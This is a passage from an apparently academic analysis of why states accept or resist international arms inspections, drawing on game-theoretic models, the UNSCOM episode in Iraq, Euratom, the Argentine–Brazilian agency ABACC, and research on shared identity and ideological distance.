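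The example fixes the no-deal values at 5 and 4, whereas the full model derives them from the other quantities. With these numbers, the monitoring state would prefer to tolerate the arming, and its no-deal value would be 5.74. The surplus would shrink to about 0.26, and detection would have to reach about 0.92 instead of 0.16. The 0.16 is therefore only an illustration, but the difference shows how much the required detection depends on what the states would lose without a deal. Rivals that expect a destructive conflict have a larger surplus to share and can accept weaker monitoring.

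### Adding inspectors

Now suppose that inspectors raise the chance of detection to 0.30. The arming state then needs a reward of only 0.22 ÷ [0.9 × (0.1 + 0.27)], or about 0.66, to make honesty worthwhile. That leaves the monitoring state with 10 − 4 − 0.66, or 5.34. The same calculation for other levels of detection gives:

| Chance of detection per period | Reward the arming state needs | Value left for the monitoring state |
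|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 5.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 5.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 | 5.76 |

Inspectors may also learn things that make attacking more worthwhile. If their findings raise the value of attacking from 5 to 5.5, the monitoring state gains more by attacking than by keeping a deal worth 5.34. The arming state can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out. Changing the reward would not help, because the arming state would cheat if the reward were smaller, and the monitoring state would have even more reason to attack if it were larger.

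Coe and Vaynman's own test for a deal with inspectors, which they call an open deal, has two conditions. The first is the inequality above, but τ is now the chance of detection under inspection, and the punishment for cheating is adjusted because the monitoring state can now attack while the other side is exposed. If the arming state's value in such a conflict is still 4, this condition still limits the monitoring state's value from attacking to 5.34.

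The second condition covers a state that expels the inspectors and then arms. If A is the monitoring state's value from attacking an open opponent, the condition is:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

With the example's numbers, this limit on A is 5.76. The last row of the table has the same figure, because a state that expels inspectors is certain to be noticed. The first limit is lower, so it sets the maximum for A here. If exposure also cut the arming state's own value in a conflict from 4 to 3.5, the first limit would rise to about 5.70, because an exposed state has more to fear from being caught.

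A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating without making an attack attractive, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. But if inspectors would learn nothing of military use, Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that inspectors can in principle detect almost any violation, that inspection costs little compared with arming, and that the monitoring state will deliver the reward. The last assumption matters a great deal in the case of Iraq.

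### What makes the trade-off severe

Some arms limits require more access for inspectors than others. Plants that make fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them with little access to other sites. Turning the material into a bomb is a small activity that a government could hide at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases to verify a ban. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Technology with both civilian and military uses also needs closer inspection, because its legal and illegal forms look alike.

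The other factor is what else the state keeps at or near the site. Inspectors will find few additional secrets if civilian companies own the buildings and a free press already reports on the country, but many more if the army owns the buildings and the government hides the condition of its economy and the loyalty of its officers.

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile and bomber forces, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that inspecting production plants would not be in their own interest either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the SALT I agreement of the 1970s succeeded because spy satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. The negotiators also chose to limit silos and submarines because satellites could count these more reliably than missiles.

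Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that does not mean the trade-off caused all of that spending. The trade-off is also hard to measure independently of the outcome, since a government that dislikes a treaty for some other reason can always say that inspection would endanger its secrets. Internal documents are therefore better evidence than public statements. In a secret 1951 estimate, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets.

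### Iraq: obstruction without weapons to hide

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq ended its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear one. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that Iraq had to prove its innocence and that the Council linked lifting economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament.

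Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had most of the country's undeclared weapons secretly destroyed in 1991, along with records that could have proved it. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025) uses Iraqi recordings and documents that American-led forces captured in 2003 to trace his government's policy of admitting only what the inspectors already knew. Iraq therefore did have something to hide when it obstructed the early inspections, though it was mostly evidence of past programmes. In September 1991, for instance, Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about nuclear weapons work.

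The policy collapsed in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. In 1990 Kamil had ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb. Iraq then moved boxes of weapons documents to a chicken farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded years later that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time, the documents showed inspectors how much Iraq had hidden for four years, and they suspected that there was more.

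UNSCOM therefore began to investigate how Iraq concealed its weapons programmes, which took inspectors to Saddam's palaces and security services. The Special Security Organization, which was responsible for hiding the programmes, also guarded Saddam. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. Coe and Vaynman argue that a search thorough enough to establish whether weapons work was hidden there would also have shown a would-be assassin how to reach him. The United States was supporting coup plots against him at the time. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in the recordings senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

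Their suspicions had some basis. Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (*Spies’ Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq*, 2002) that undercover American agents on the UN teams had planted a device in Baghdad in 1998 to listen to Saddam's telephone calls. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a separate report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications for purposes unrelated to its work.

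In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, the United States had obtained information about Saddam's security services through UNSCOM, and this helped it choose targets. An American official told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served "regime-change activities". That denial does not cover intelligence that the United States gathered through UNSCOM for its own purposes.

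Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003. No weapons of mass destruction turned up. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The United States therefore had reason to want close monitoring, but it was wrong to treat Iraq's resistance as proof of hidden weapons. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

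### Other explanations of the Iraqi case

Pauly argues instead that Iraq was defiant mainly because Saddam came to expect punishment whatever he did. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told advisers that he could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. On this account, making inspections safer for Iraq would not have been enough, because Washington offered no reward for compliance. This casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and avoided the war.

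Pauly does find evidence that Iraq saw inspection as a threat to Saddam's rule, especially after 1998, when the United States made removing him official policy. Fear of exposure seems to explain which sites Iraq obstructed, while despair about sanctions seems to explain why it eventually gave up on inspection. Neither explains very well why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when the threat to him was greatest, and Pauly concedes that his theory fails this test. Coe and Vaynman could answer that, with an invasion looming, keeping inspectors out had become more dangerous than admitting them.

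Disorder may explain some of Iraq's behaviour. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes a leadership struggling to decide how much to reveal. In Pauly's summary, Iraq's divided bureaucracy had trouble carrying out orders to cooperate because officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Pauly found no new evidence in the captured records for the older theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

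Other scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped pursuing such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the whole country at modest cost. But the Survey Group did so after Iraq's government had fallen and the country was occupied. Its success shows that a search could settle the facts, but not that a government still in power could have survived such a search.

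### Is this a regime-type effect?

Autocrats arguably have more to fear from inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam dominated decisions so completely that Iraq's strategy was his alone. When one man rules this way, information about his guards and movements could help someone bring down the government. Searching a prime minister's residence might cause embarrassment, but a democratic government does not depend on keeping its leader's whereabouts secret. Closed societies also have more left to reveal, and Coe and Vaynman predict that two open rivals should reach agreements more easily than two closed ones. They leave that prediction for others to test.

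But democratic Britain also resisted inspection. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, but did not agree to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress, and the naval treaties had no inspectors. Armies could call up conscripts quickly, and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on armies or air forces would have required inspection.

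France, which was also a democracy, insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed militarily weaker. Britain opposed them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The following year, the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and British officials feared that inspection would show the French how little the promise was worth.

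Britain was therefore hiding its weakness partly from France, a friend that it had no reason to think would attack. In the model, the danger is that the monitoring state will use what it learns against the state it inspects. The case supports the broad idea that governments refuse inspection to protect damaging secrets, but it fits the model less closely.

The Allies had already inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and historians disagree about how well that went. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought it had worked. Keiger (2006) compares it with UNSCOM and argues that disputes among the victors and the inspectors' lack of their own intelligence hampered both efforts, and that each lasted barely seven years. The two views are compatible if inspectors could establish the facts but their governments could not agree on what to do about them.

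American governments have had similar fears. Between the world wars, officials worried that inspection would let Japan learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. During negotiations on chemical weapons in 1984, the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all government facilities, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed any rule that would expose unrelated military sites. Coe and Vaynman also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

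In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where visitors would learn nothing about its other forces. During the freeze negotiations of the 1960s it even proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. It later accepted the INF inspections too, after its leadership decided that the military had exaggerated the risks.

These cases show that not only autocracies fear inspectors, but there are too few of them to show whether autocracies refuse inspection more often. Regime type probably matters indirectly, by affecting how much a government keeps secret and how closely the ruler's safety depends on that secrecy. Researchers could learn more by comparing personal dictatorships that a foreign power is trying to overthrow with those that have no such enemy. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the dictatorships without one should be much more willing to admit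 inspectors.

### Can an international body keep the secrets?

A neutral body could do the inspecting and report only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could in principle remove the trade-off altogether. But both sides would have to trust the body to report any cheating it found and to keep out their rivals' spies. UNSCOM, an international body, failed to keep out American intelligence.

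Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson are more optimistic about how well international organisations can protect sensitive information, though they study a slightly different problem. Governments often have evidence that another state is breaking the rules but keep quiet because revealing it would show how they got it. The other state could then switch communication channels, move a facility or arrest an informant. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* gives the example of 1978, when the United States had intelligence that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Publicity would have helped other countries to act, but the United States withheld what it knew.

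Carnegie and Carson's solution is a confidentiality system, meaning rules and infrastructure that limit who inside an organisation can see sensitive material. They argue that an organisation handling sensitive information should work more like a bank vault, so that a government can share what it knows with a few officials, who can then act on it without publishing it. Other scholars have usually valued international organisations for spreading information.

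The best evidence for this comes from the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, set out the argument as it applies to nuclear intelligence, and Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, tested it with new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and on all known cases of proliferation. They found that when the IAEA protected intelligence better, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing follows closely from the argument, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better protection, because other changes in the same years, such as wider inspection rights, could have contributed.

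This evidence concerns the governments that supply intelligence, not the states that inspectors visit. Good confidentiality may make a host more nervous, because a rival can secretly tell inspectors where to look and the host cannot see or dispute the evidence. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states with intelligence gain a subtle influence over the organisation because they choose what to share. But Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence sharing is critical to effective verification, despite the risks to both the intelligence agencies and the inspectorate. An inspectorate with its own satellites and analysts would depend less on its members' intelligence, and a host would have less reason to suspect it of working for those members.

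Carnegie and Carson's example from trade is closer to the position of an inspected state. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada had information that could have helped clear it but withheld much of it, even though this made it look guilty. A trustworthy vault might solve that problem, because the worst result of a leak would probably be lost business. Saddam would have needed a much stronger guarantee, because a leak about his guards could have got him killed.

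## Shared identity and ideological distance

How strong a guarantee a government wants before it opens a site depends partly on who will inspect it. Political scientists have made two separate arguments about this, one based on shared identity and the other on ideological distance. Identity and ideology don't always go together. North and South Korea share a language and centuries of history but are far apart ideologically, while Cuba and Vietnam have similar views on world politics and very different cultures.

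### Why open-ended authority needs common norms

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) starts from the fact that no treaty can foresee every situation. A general-purpose organisation has an open-ended treaty, so its members often have to judge whether a partner is keeping to the spirit of the agreement, and a court can enforce only what the treaty says.

People with a common background are more likely to interpret conduct in the same way. They are also more willing to do each other favours without knowing when or how they will be repaid, which is known as diffuse reciprocity. Hooghe and colleagues compare an agreement that relies on this to a marriage. A task-specific organisation needs much less trust of this kind, so states with little else in common can join it.

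They illustrate the argument with Britain's debate in 1950 over whether to help found the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Harry Legge-Bourke, a Conservative member of parliament, thought Europeans had too little in common for a federation to work. Stafford Cripps, the Labour chancellor, objected to letting an independent authority override governments and parliaments. Cripps's objection was about control rather than identity, so a government could raise it against even its closest friends.

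The theory predicts that an inspectorate with a narrow, well-defined task does not need a shared identity among participating states. Shared identity should matter only if the inspectorate can extend its own mandate or belongs to a wider organisation that can.

### How the researchers measured community

Hooghe and colleagues measured community among organisations' members indirectly, because no survey asks people in every country how much they have in common with the citizens of every other. For each of 76 organisations in each year from 1950 to 2010, they recorded how far the members shared a religion, a culture, a region, a type of political regime and a legal tradition. They combined these five indicators statistically into one community score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averages 0.59 in general-purpose organisations and 0.26 in task-specific ones. The median general-purpose organisation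 has ten members, compared with 110 for the median task-specific one.

Political regime is one of the five components, so the study does not test identity against regime type. The component measures similarity, so a group of similar autocracies scores as high on it as a group of similar democracies. In the book's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019), each of the five components is associated with open-ended treaties when tested alone, and in the comparison across organisations the association is slightly stronger for political regime than for any other component. The members' average level of democracy has no significant relationship with the type of treaty once the model includes community. Sharing a type of government may therefore matter more than being democratic, at least for open-ended cooperation.

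The indicators measure resemblance rather than feeling, which is an obvious weakness because neighbours with the same religion and legal system may detest each other. As a check, the researchers replaced the score with a measure of shared history, such as past membership of the same federation or colonial empire. This measure also predicted open-ended treaties, though less strongly.

### From community to delegation

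The results link community to delegation in three steps. First, organisations with more community are more likely to have open-ended treaties. A rise of one standard deviation in the community score goes with a 336% increase in the odds. Second, organisations with open-ended treaties take on more work. From their founding to 2010, general-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy areas from a list of 25, while task-specific ones added about one. Third, organisations with a wider range of work delegate more, because their members need an independent secretariat to prepare decisions and a court to settle disputes.

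Hooghe and colleagues estimate that each additional policy area is associated with a rise of 0.015 in delegation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 6.2 areas that a typical general-purpose organisation added would correspond to a rise of about 0.09. Hooghe and colleagues also ran a two-stage model that uses only the growth in policy areas that community and treaty type predict. In that model, each area is associated with a rise of 0.026, or about 0.16 for 6.2 areas. Both estimates, like Tallberg and Vikberg's, compare each organisation with itself over time.

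This is good evidence that similar states build organisations that gradually acquire authority, but much weaker evidence that they would give an inspectorate more power over a fixed task, since in this account community works mainly by widening the range of tasks. The link between the range of tasks and delegation also seems weaker in security. In organisations whose main business is a core state power such as defence or policing, each added policy area is associated with a rise of only about 0.005 in delegation, a third of the rise elsewhere, although this estimate is imprecise.

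The delegation score covers six kinds of decision, including admitting members and passing the budget (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017, *From Scoring to Aggregation*). Like Tallberg and Vikberg's measure, it leaves out inspectors' access to sites. Inspectorates that neighbouring states have set up for themselves are better evidence of whether identity affects access.

### Euratom: inspectors among neighbours

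The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is probably the best case for the identity argument. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it in 1957 alongside the European Economic Community. All six were Western European democracies with a Christian heritage and civil-law systems. Their treaty let a common commission send its own inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, with a right of access to places, records and the people who handled nuclear material. If a plant resisted, the commission could ask the European Court of Justice for an order to admit the inspectors.

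The commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after the company exported uranium without accounting for it properly. Few other inspectorates have had similar power over private firms.

It isn't clear that a common identity produced this arrangement. The six founded Euratom only twelve years after a war in which Germany had occupied most of the others. One purpose of the controls was to keep watch on West Germany's nuclear industry, which would have been unnecessary if its neighbours had fully trusted it. The members also wanted American reactors and fuel, and the United States required safeguards on what it supplied. Identity may explain why they chose a supranational commission for the job, but they wanted inspection largely because of fear and commercial interest.

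The treaty also exempts material assigned to defence. France was working towards its first nuclear test, held in 1960, and did not open its weapons programme to its partners. The six states' sense of community was therefore strong enough for them to open their civilian plants, but not their most secret sites.

Shared identity can also make inspection less convincing to everyone else. During the 1960s negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves. Under a compromise agreed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings independently. A group of friendly states that wants outsiders to believe its inspections may therefore have to admit outside inspectors.

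### Argentina and Brazil: opening up to each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for leadership in South America, and under military rule both built nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones, all working for the joint agency. The same year, the two countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the IAEA that brought in international inspectors.

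The five indicators of community can't explain the timing. Argentina and Brazil were neighbours with mostly Catholic populations and civil-law systems in 1991, but also in 1975, when they distrusted each other. Their political regimes had changed by 1991, but they were not obviously less alike before, since both were military dictatorships in the late 1970s.

Democratisation fits the timing better, though not perfectly. The rapprochement began under the generals, who settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1983, shortly before handing over power, Argentina's military government told Brazil that it was about to announce a uranium enrichment plant. But the biggest steps came under civilians. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985, and in 1987 and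 1988 each showed the other a previously secret enrichment plant. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on formal inspection.

Civilian presidents had their own reasons to want inspectors. Inspection helped them control programmes that the armed forces had run in secret, and it improved their countries' access to foreign technology and credit. A sense of common identity grew in these years, and regional leaders encouraged it through the trade bloc Mercosur, also founded in 1991. But this sense of identity seems to have been at least as much a result of the opening as a cause of it.

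### Argentina and Brazil: resisting the Additional Protocol

By the end of 2024, Argentina and Brazil were still among the 47 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. Both were democracies that had renounced nuclear weapons and already received inspectors from two agencies. If regime type or a general willingness to be inspected explained acceptance of the protocol, they should have been among the first to accept it.

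Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol partly on grounds of fairness. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out further obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also argue that the Protocol is voluntary and that ABACC and the IAEA together already provide enough assurance.

Secrecy is another reason. The Brazilian navy developed the centrifuges that enrich the country's uranium, and it is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, so they largely exclude workshops that make centrifuge parts but handle no uranium. The Additional Protocol requires a state to declare such workshops and allows inspectors to visit them, so it would bring inspectors closer to the industrial and naval technology that Brazil most wants to protect.

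A dispute in 2004 suggests that this concern is genuine. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new commercial plant in Resende behind panels and would not let IAEA inspectors see them, saying the design was a trade secret. Under the settlement, inspectors could check the uranium going in and out and see the pipes and valves, but not the centrifuges. This managed access worked because the IAEA could account for the uranium without knowing how the centrifuges were built.

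Argentina has no submarine programme comparable to Brazil's, so it has less to hide, and it successfully exports research reactors, so it has more to gain from a good reputation. Its officials have generally been less hostile to the Additional Protocol than Brazil's. Argentina has held back largely because ABACC is a joint system and signing alone would isolate Brazil. In this respect, the friendship between the two countries has led to less international inspection than Argentina might have accepted on its own.

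Brazil could also refuse the Additional Protocol and keep its secrets without losing much trade. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology and made the Protocol a normal condition of sale. But it accepted membership of a regional inspection system as an interim alternative, an exception that obviously benefited ABACC.

Ideology does not explain Brazil's position very well either. The position has hardly changed between the left-wing governments of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing one of Jair Bolsonaro, who admired Donald Trump and wanted closer ties with the United States. In 2022 Brazil was in talks with the IAEA about special procedures for the submarine's fuel, which inspectors will not be able to track in the usual way while the vessel is at sea. These talks are probably a better guide to Brazil's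 future attitude than the president's ideology.

On balance, democratisation and the end of the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil contributed most to the creation of ABACC. Shared identity probably made a bilateral agency easier to imagine and run. The main reasons neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol are naval and commercial secrecy, resentment of an unequal treaty and the mild consequences of refusing. The best evidence for giving secrecy so much weight is that Brazil, which has the submarine programme, objects more strongly than Argentina, although they share the same agency and a similar political history. That conclusion would need revising if Brazil signed the Protocol while its naval technology remained as sensitive as it is now.

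### Whose principles does an institution advance?

Ideological distance is the difference between what governments want from the international order, regardless of how similar their peoples are. Voeten, in the introduction to *Ideology and International Institutions* (2021), argues that much of the conflict over multilateral institutions takes place in a low-dimensional ideological space, meaning that a state's position on one or two scales largely predicts its side in disputes over trade rules, human rights and intervention. An institution built on general principles favours the states that already hold them, so other states have reason to oppose it even if they would gain something from cooperation.

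Researchers estimate states' ideological positions from their votes in the UN General Assembly. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, placed states on a single scale for each year from 1946 to 2012, according to their stance towards the US-led liberal order. In such a model, each state has a position, called its ideal point, and each resolution divides the scale. States well to one side of the division tend to vote yes, those well to the other side tend to vote no, and those near it may abstain.

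Counting how often two states vote together would be misleading because the agenda changes. If the UN General Assembly held twice as many votes on the Middle East one year, two states that disagreed about the Middle East would seem to drift apart even if neither had changed its position. Bailey and colleagues used the content of resolutions to make the years comparable. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, later examined whether a second scale was needed.

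Voeten's spatial model uses such positions to analyse cooperation. Each state cares about its own policy and about the policies of others. A simple way to write this for two states is:

loss to state *i* = (pᵢ − xᵢ)² + w × (pⱼ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the state's ideal point, pᵢ is its own policy, pⱼ is the other state's policy, and w is how much the other state's policy affects it. Suppose that state A's ideal point is 2, state B's is 8, and w is 0.5. If each state sets its policy at its own ideal point, each loses 0.5 × 6², or 18. If both adopt a policy of 5, each loses 3² + 0.5 × 3², or 13.5, so both are better off. But if an institution commits both to a policy of 3, A's loss falls to 1.5 while B's rises to 37.5. Both states want to cooperate, but B will accept only a common policy above about 4.5, and A only one below about 5.5.

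### An inspectorate placed near one state

Ideology can matter even when an inspectorate only reports facts and does not choose policies, because facts need interpreting. According to a *Book Review* of Voeten's work in *The Rest Journal*, ideology also influences how information is distributed and interpreted. A government has reason to discount advice from experts whose goals differ from its own, because it cannot tell whether they have slanted their conclusions. Differing goals matter less when the government can verify the conclusions itself, so even enemies can both believe a measurement that each can repeat.

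The numbers in this illustration are invented. State A is again at 2 and state B at 8, and the inspectorate is at 3. Each state would gain 4 from a working inspection system. Let s be the share of the inspectorate's findings that rest on judgement the states can't check. A state's loss from inspection is s times its distance from the inspectorate, because an unsympathetic inspectorate may treat the state harshly and its rival leniently. A state accepts inspection if its gain exceeds its loss.

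| States' positions | Inspectorate's position | Share resting on judgement (s) | A's net gain | B's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | B refuses |
| 2 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both accept |
| 2 and 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Both accept |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Both refuse |

Moving the inspectorate to the middle can save the agreement only if the states are not too far apart. If D is the distance between the states and g is what each gains from inspection, both can accept some position for the inspectorate only if s × D is no more than 2g. Making the findings easier to check lowers s, which in this example has the same effect as bringing the states closer together. An AI inspectorate that counted chips could have a low s, while one that decided whether a model was dangerous would have a much higher s.

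Governments behave as if an inspectorate's position matters. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation over which states sit on the IAEA's Board of Governors, the smaller of its two policymaking bodies. Ordinary people seem to think similarly. Stockholm University's *Trust in international organizations is shaped by ideology* reports research by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg showing that how people perceive an organisation's ideological leaning affects their trust in it.

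A secretariat may favour a powerful member even if its staff have no ideology. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, model a development bank whose staff care only about getting projects approved. The staff recommend some weak projects because the dominant state likes them. As their expertise improves, they depend less on that state's support, and the state may eventually leave because it no longer gets enough in return. An inspectorate doesn't seek approval for projects, but it needs money, intelligence and political backing from its strongest members. If the same logic applies, its members could have to choose between an inspectorate that a great power trusts too much and one that the great power abandons.

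### What the statistics show about distance

The best available statistical test gives the ideological argument only partial support. Hooghe and colleagues used the ideal points to calculate how close the members of each of their 76 organisations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In general-purpose organisations, a 0.1 rise in closeness was associated with a rise of about 0.025 in delegation, after controlling for factors such as wealth, democracy and the number of members. In task-specific organisations, the estimate was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.01. Closeness was not significantly related to pooling in either type.

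Even the result for general-purpose organisations is fragile. When the researchers replaced organisation type in the model with the number of policy areas each organisation covered, closeness was no longer significantly related to delegation. An earlier test by Hooghe and Marks on 72 organisations found no effect of differences in UN votes. However, it used a cruder index of voting similarity, and they warned that a proper test would need better data.

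The direction of causation is also uncertain, because governments that work together under a common authority may come to think alike. Nanou, in *Delegation Under Contestation*, sets out to test whether consensus precedes delegation or results from it. Until that is known, even a strong correlation would not show that ideological agreement makes states willing to delegate.

Risse found that democracies are more inclined to support nuclear measures sponsored by other democracies. This fits the ideological account, but it concerns votes for proposals. No comparable study relates the ideological distance between two states to the access they give each other's inspectors.

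### Inspections between ideological enemies

Ideological distance does not make inspection impossible. The treaties with the highest intrusiveness scores are mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Iran nuclear deal scores almost as high. The US-Soviet treaties may be weaker evidence, because Soviet foreign policy had moved towards Western positions under Mikhail Gorbachev by the time the INF Treaty and START I were signed. Iran, however, remained hostile to the American-led order in 2015 and still accepted close monitoring.

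A more promising reply is that ideological distance harms delegation to a third body more than it harms reciprocal inspection. When two states inspect each other, each draws its own conclusions from what its own people have seen, so neither has to trust the judgement of the other or of a supposedly neutral official. Each can also retaliate in kind if the other obstructs a visit. A third body makes some of these judgements for the states, and its verdict can influence other governments, so its political leaning matters more.

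Soviet behaviour in the test ban talks of 1961 supports this reply. The negotiators had been discussing a control system under a single neutral administrator. The Soviet Union then demanded a council of one Western, one communist and one neutral member that could act only unanimously. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. However, the Soviet Union was also trying to keep the number of inspections on its territory very low, whoever carried them out, so the episode is imperfect evidence.

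The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) offers similar support. Its 22 members, from NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, were numerous enough to justify a joint inspectorate, but they chose to inspect each other. This suggests that the number of parties is not the only factor in whether a treaty has its own inspectors.

Chemical weapons are a counterexample. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a bilateral agreement to destroy most of their stocks under mutual inspection. The two sides never settled all the details of verification, and the agreement never took effect. Both the United States and Russia then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admitted its international inspectors. The two rivals thus accepted inspection by an international body after failing to bring mutual inspection into force, although the prospect of the wider treaty may have made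 the bilateral one seem less urgent.

Iran fits the reply even less well. It accepted inspection by the IAEA, in which the United States has great influence, but would almost certainly have refused American inspectors. A weaker state facing a hostile great power may tolerate inspection only by a third body, even one that isn't fully neutral. Iran was also under heavy sanctions, so its acceptance doesn't show what it would have chosen freely. But the sanctions don't explain why it preferred the IAEA to American inspectors.

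These cases suggest that rivals dislike discretion, whether or not a third body exercises it. The zero result for task-specific organisations is consistent with this, since their treaties leave less room for judgement. A dispute within the IAEA also fits. In the early 2010s, the agency was developing an approach to replace its mainly facility-by-facility one. The new approach assessed each state's nuclear activities as a whole, using a wider range of information. Russia led the objections, arguing that this could make safeguards subjective and political. Russia had accepted the agency's authority to count material but was much less willing to let it form an overall judgement.

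Researchers could test the two versions against each other with data on individual inspection arrangements. They would need to record how far apart ideologically the states were when they signed, who inspected, how much access the inspectors had and how much the findings depended on judgement. They would also need to control for the number of parties and the balance of power between them. If states that were far apart chose third-party bodies as often as similar states did, and gave them as much access, the claim that distance especially harms delegation would be wrong. If they also gave those bodies as much discretion, the narrower version would be wrong too.

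## Sovereignty as a reason to refuse or limit inspectors

Governments that keep inspectors out usually appeal to sovereignty. They seldom admit that they fear what inspectors might learn or that they distrust the inspectorate's politics. "Sovereignty" can mean a legal right, the autonomy a state would lose by accepting inspection, or a political doctrine, and an appeal to it may be convincing in one sense but weak in another.

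### Right, cost and doctrine

As a legal right, sovereignty bars foreign officials from exercising authority on a state's territory without its consent. Inspection under a treaty respects this right because the state consents when it joins. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that the ability to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. Legal sovereignty therefore explains why inspectors normally need a treaty, but not why some states sign and others refuse.

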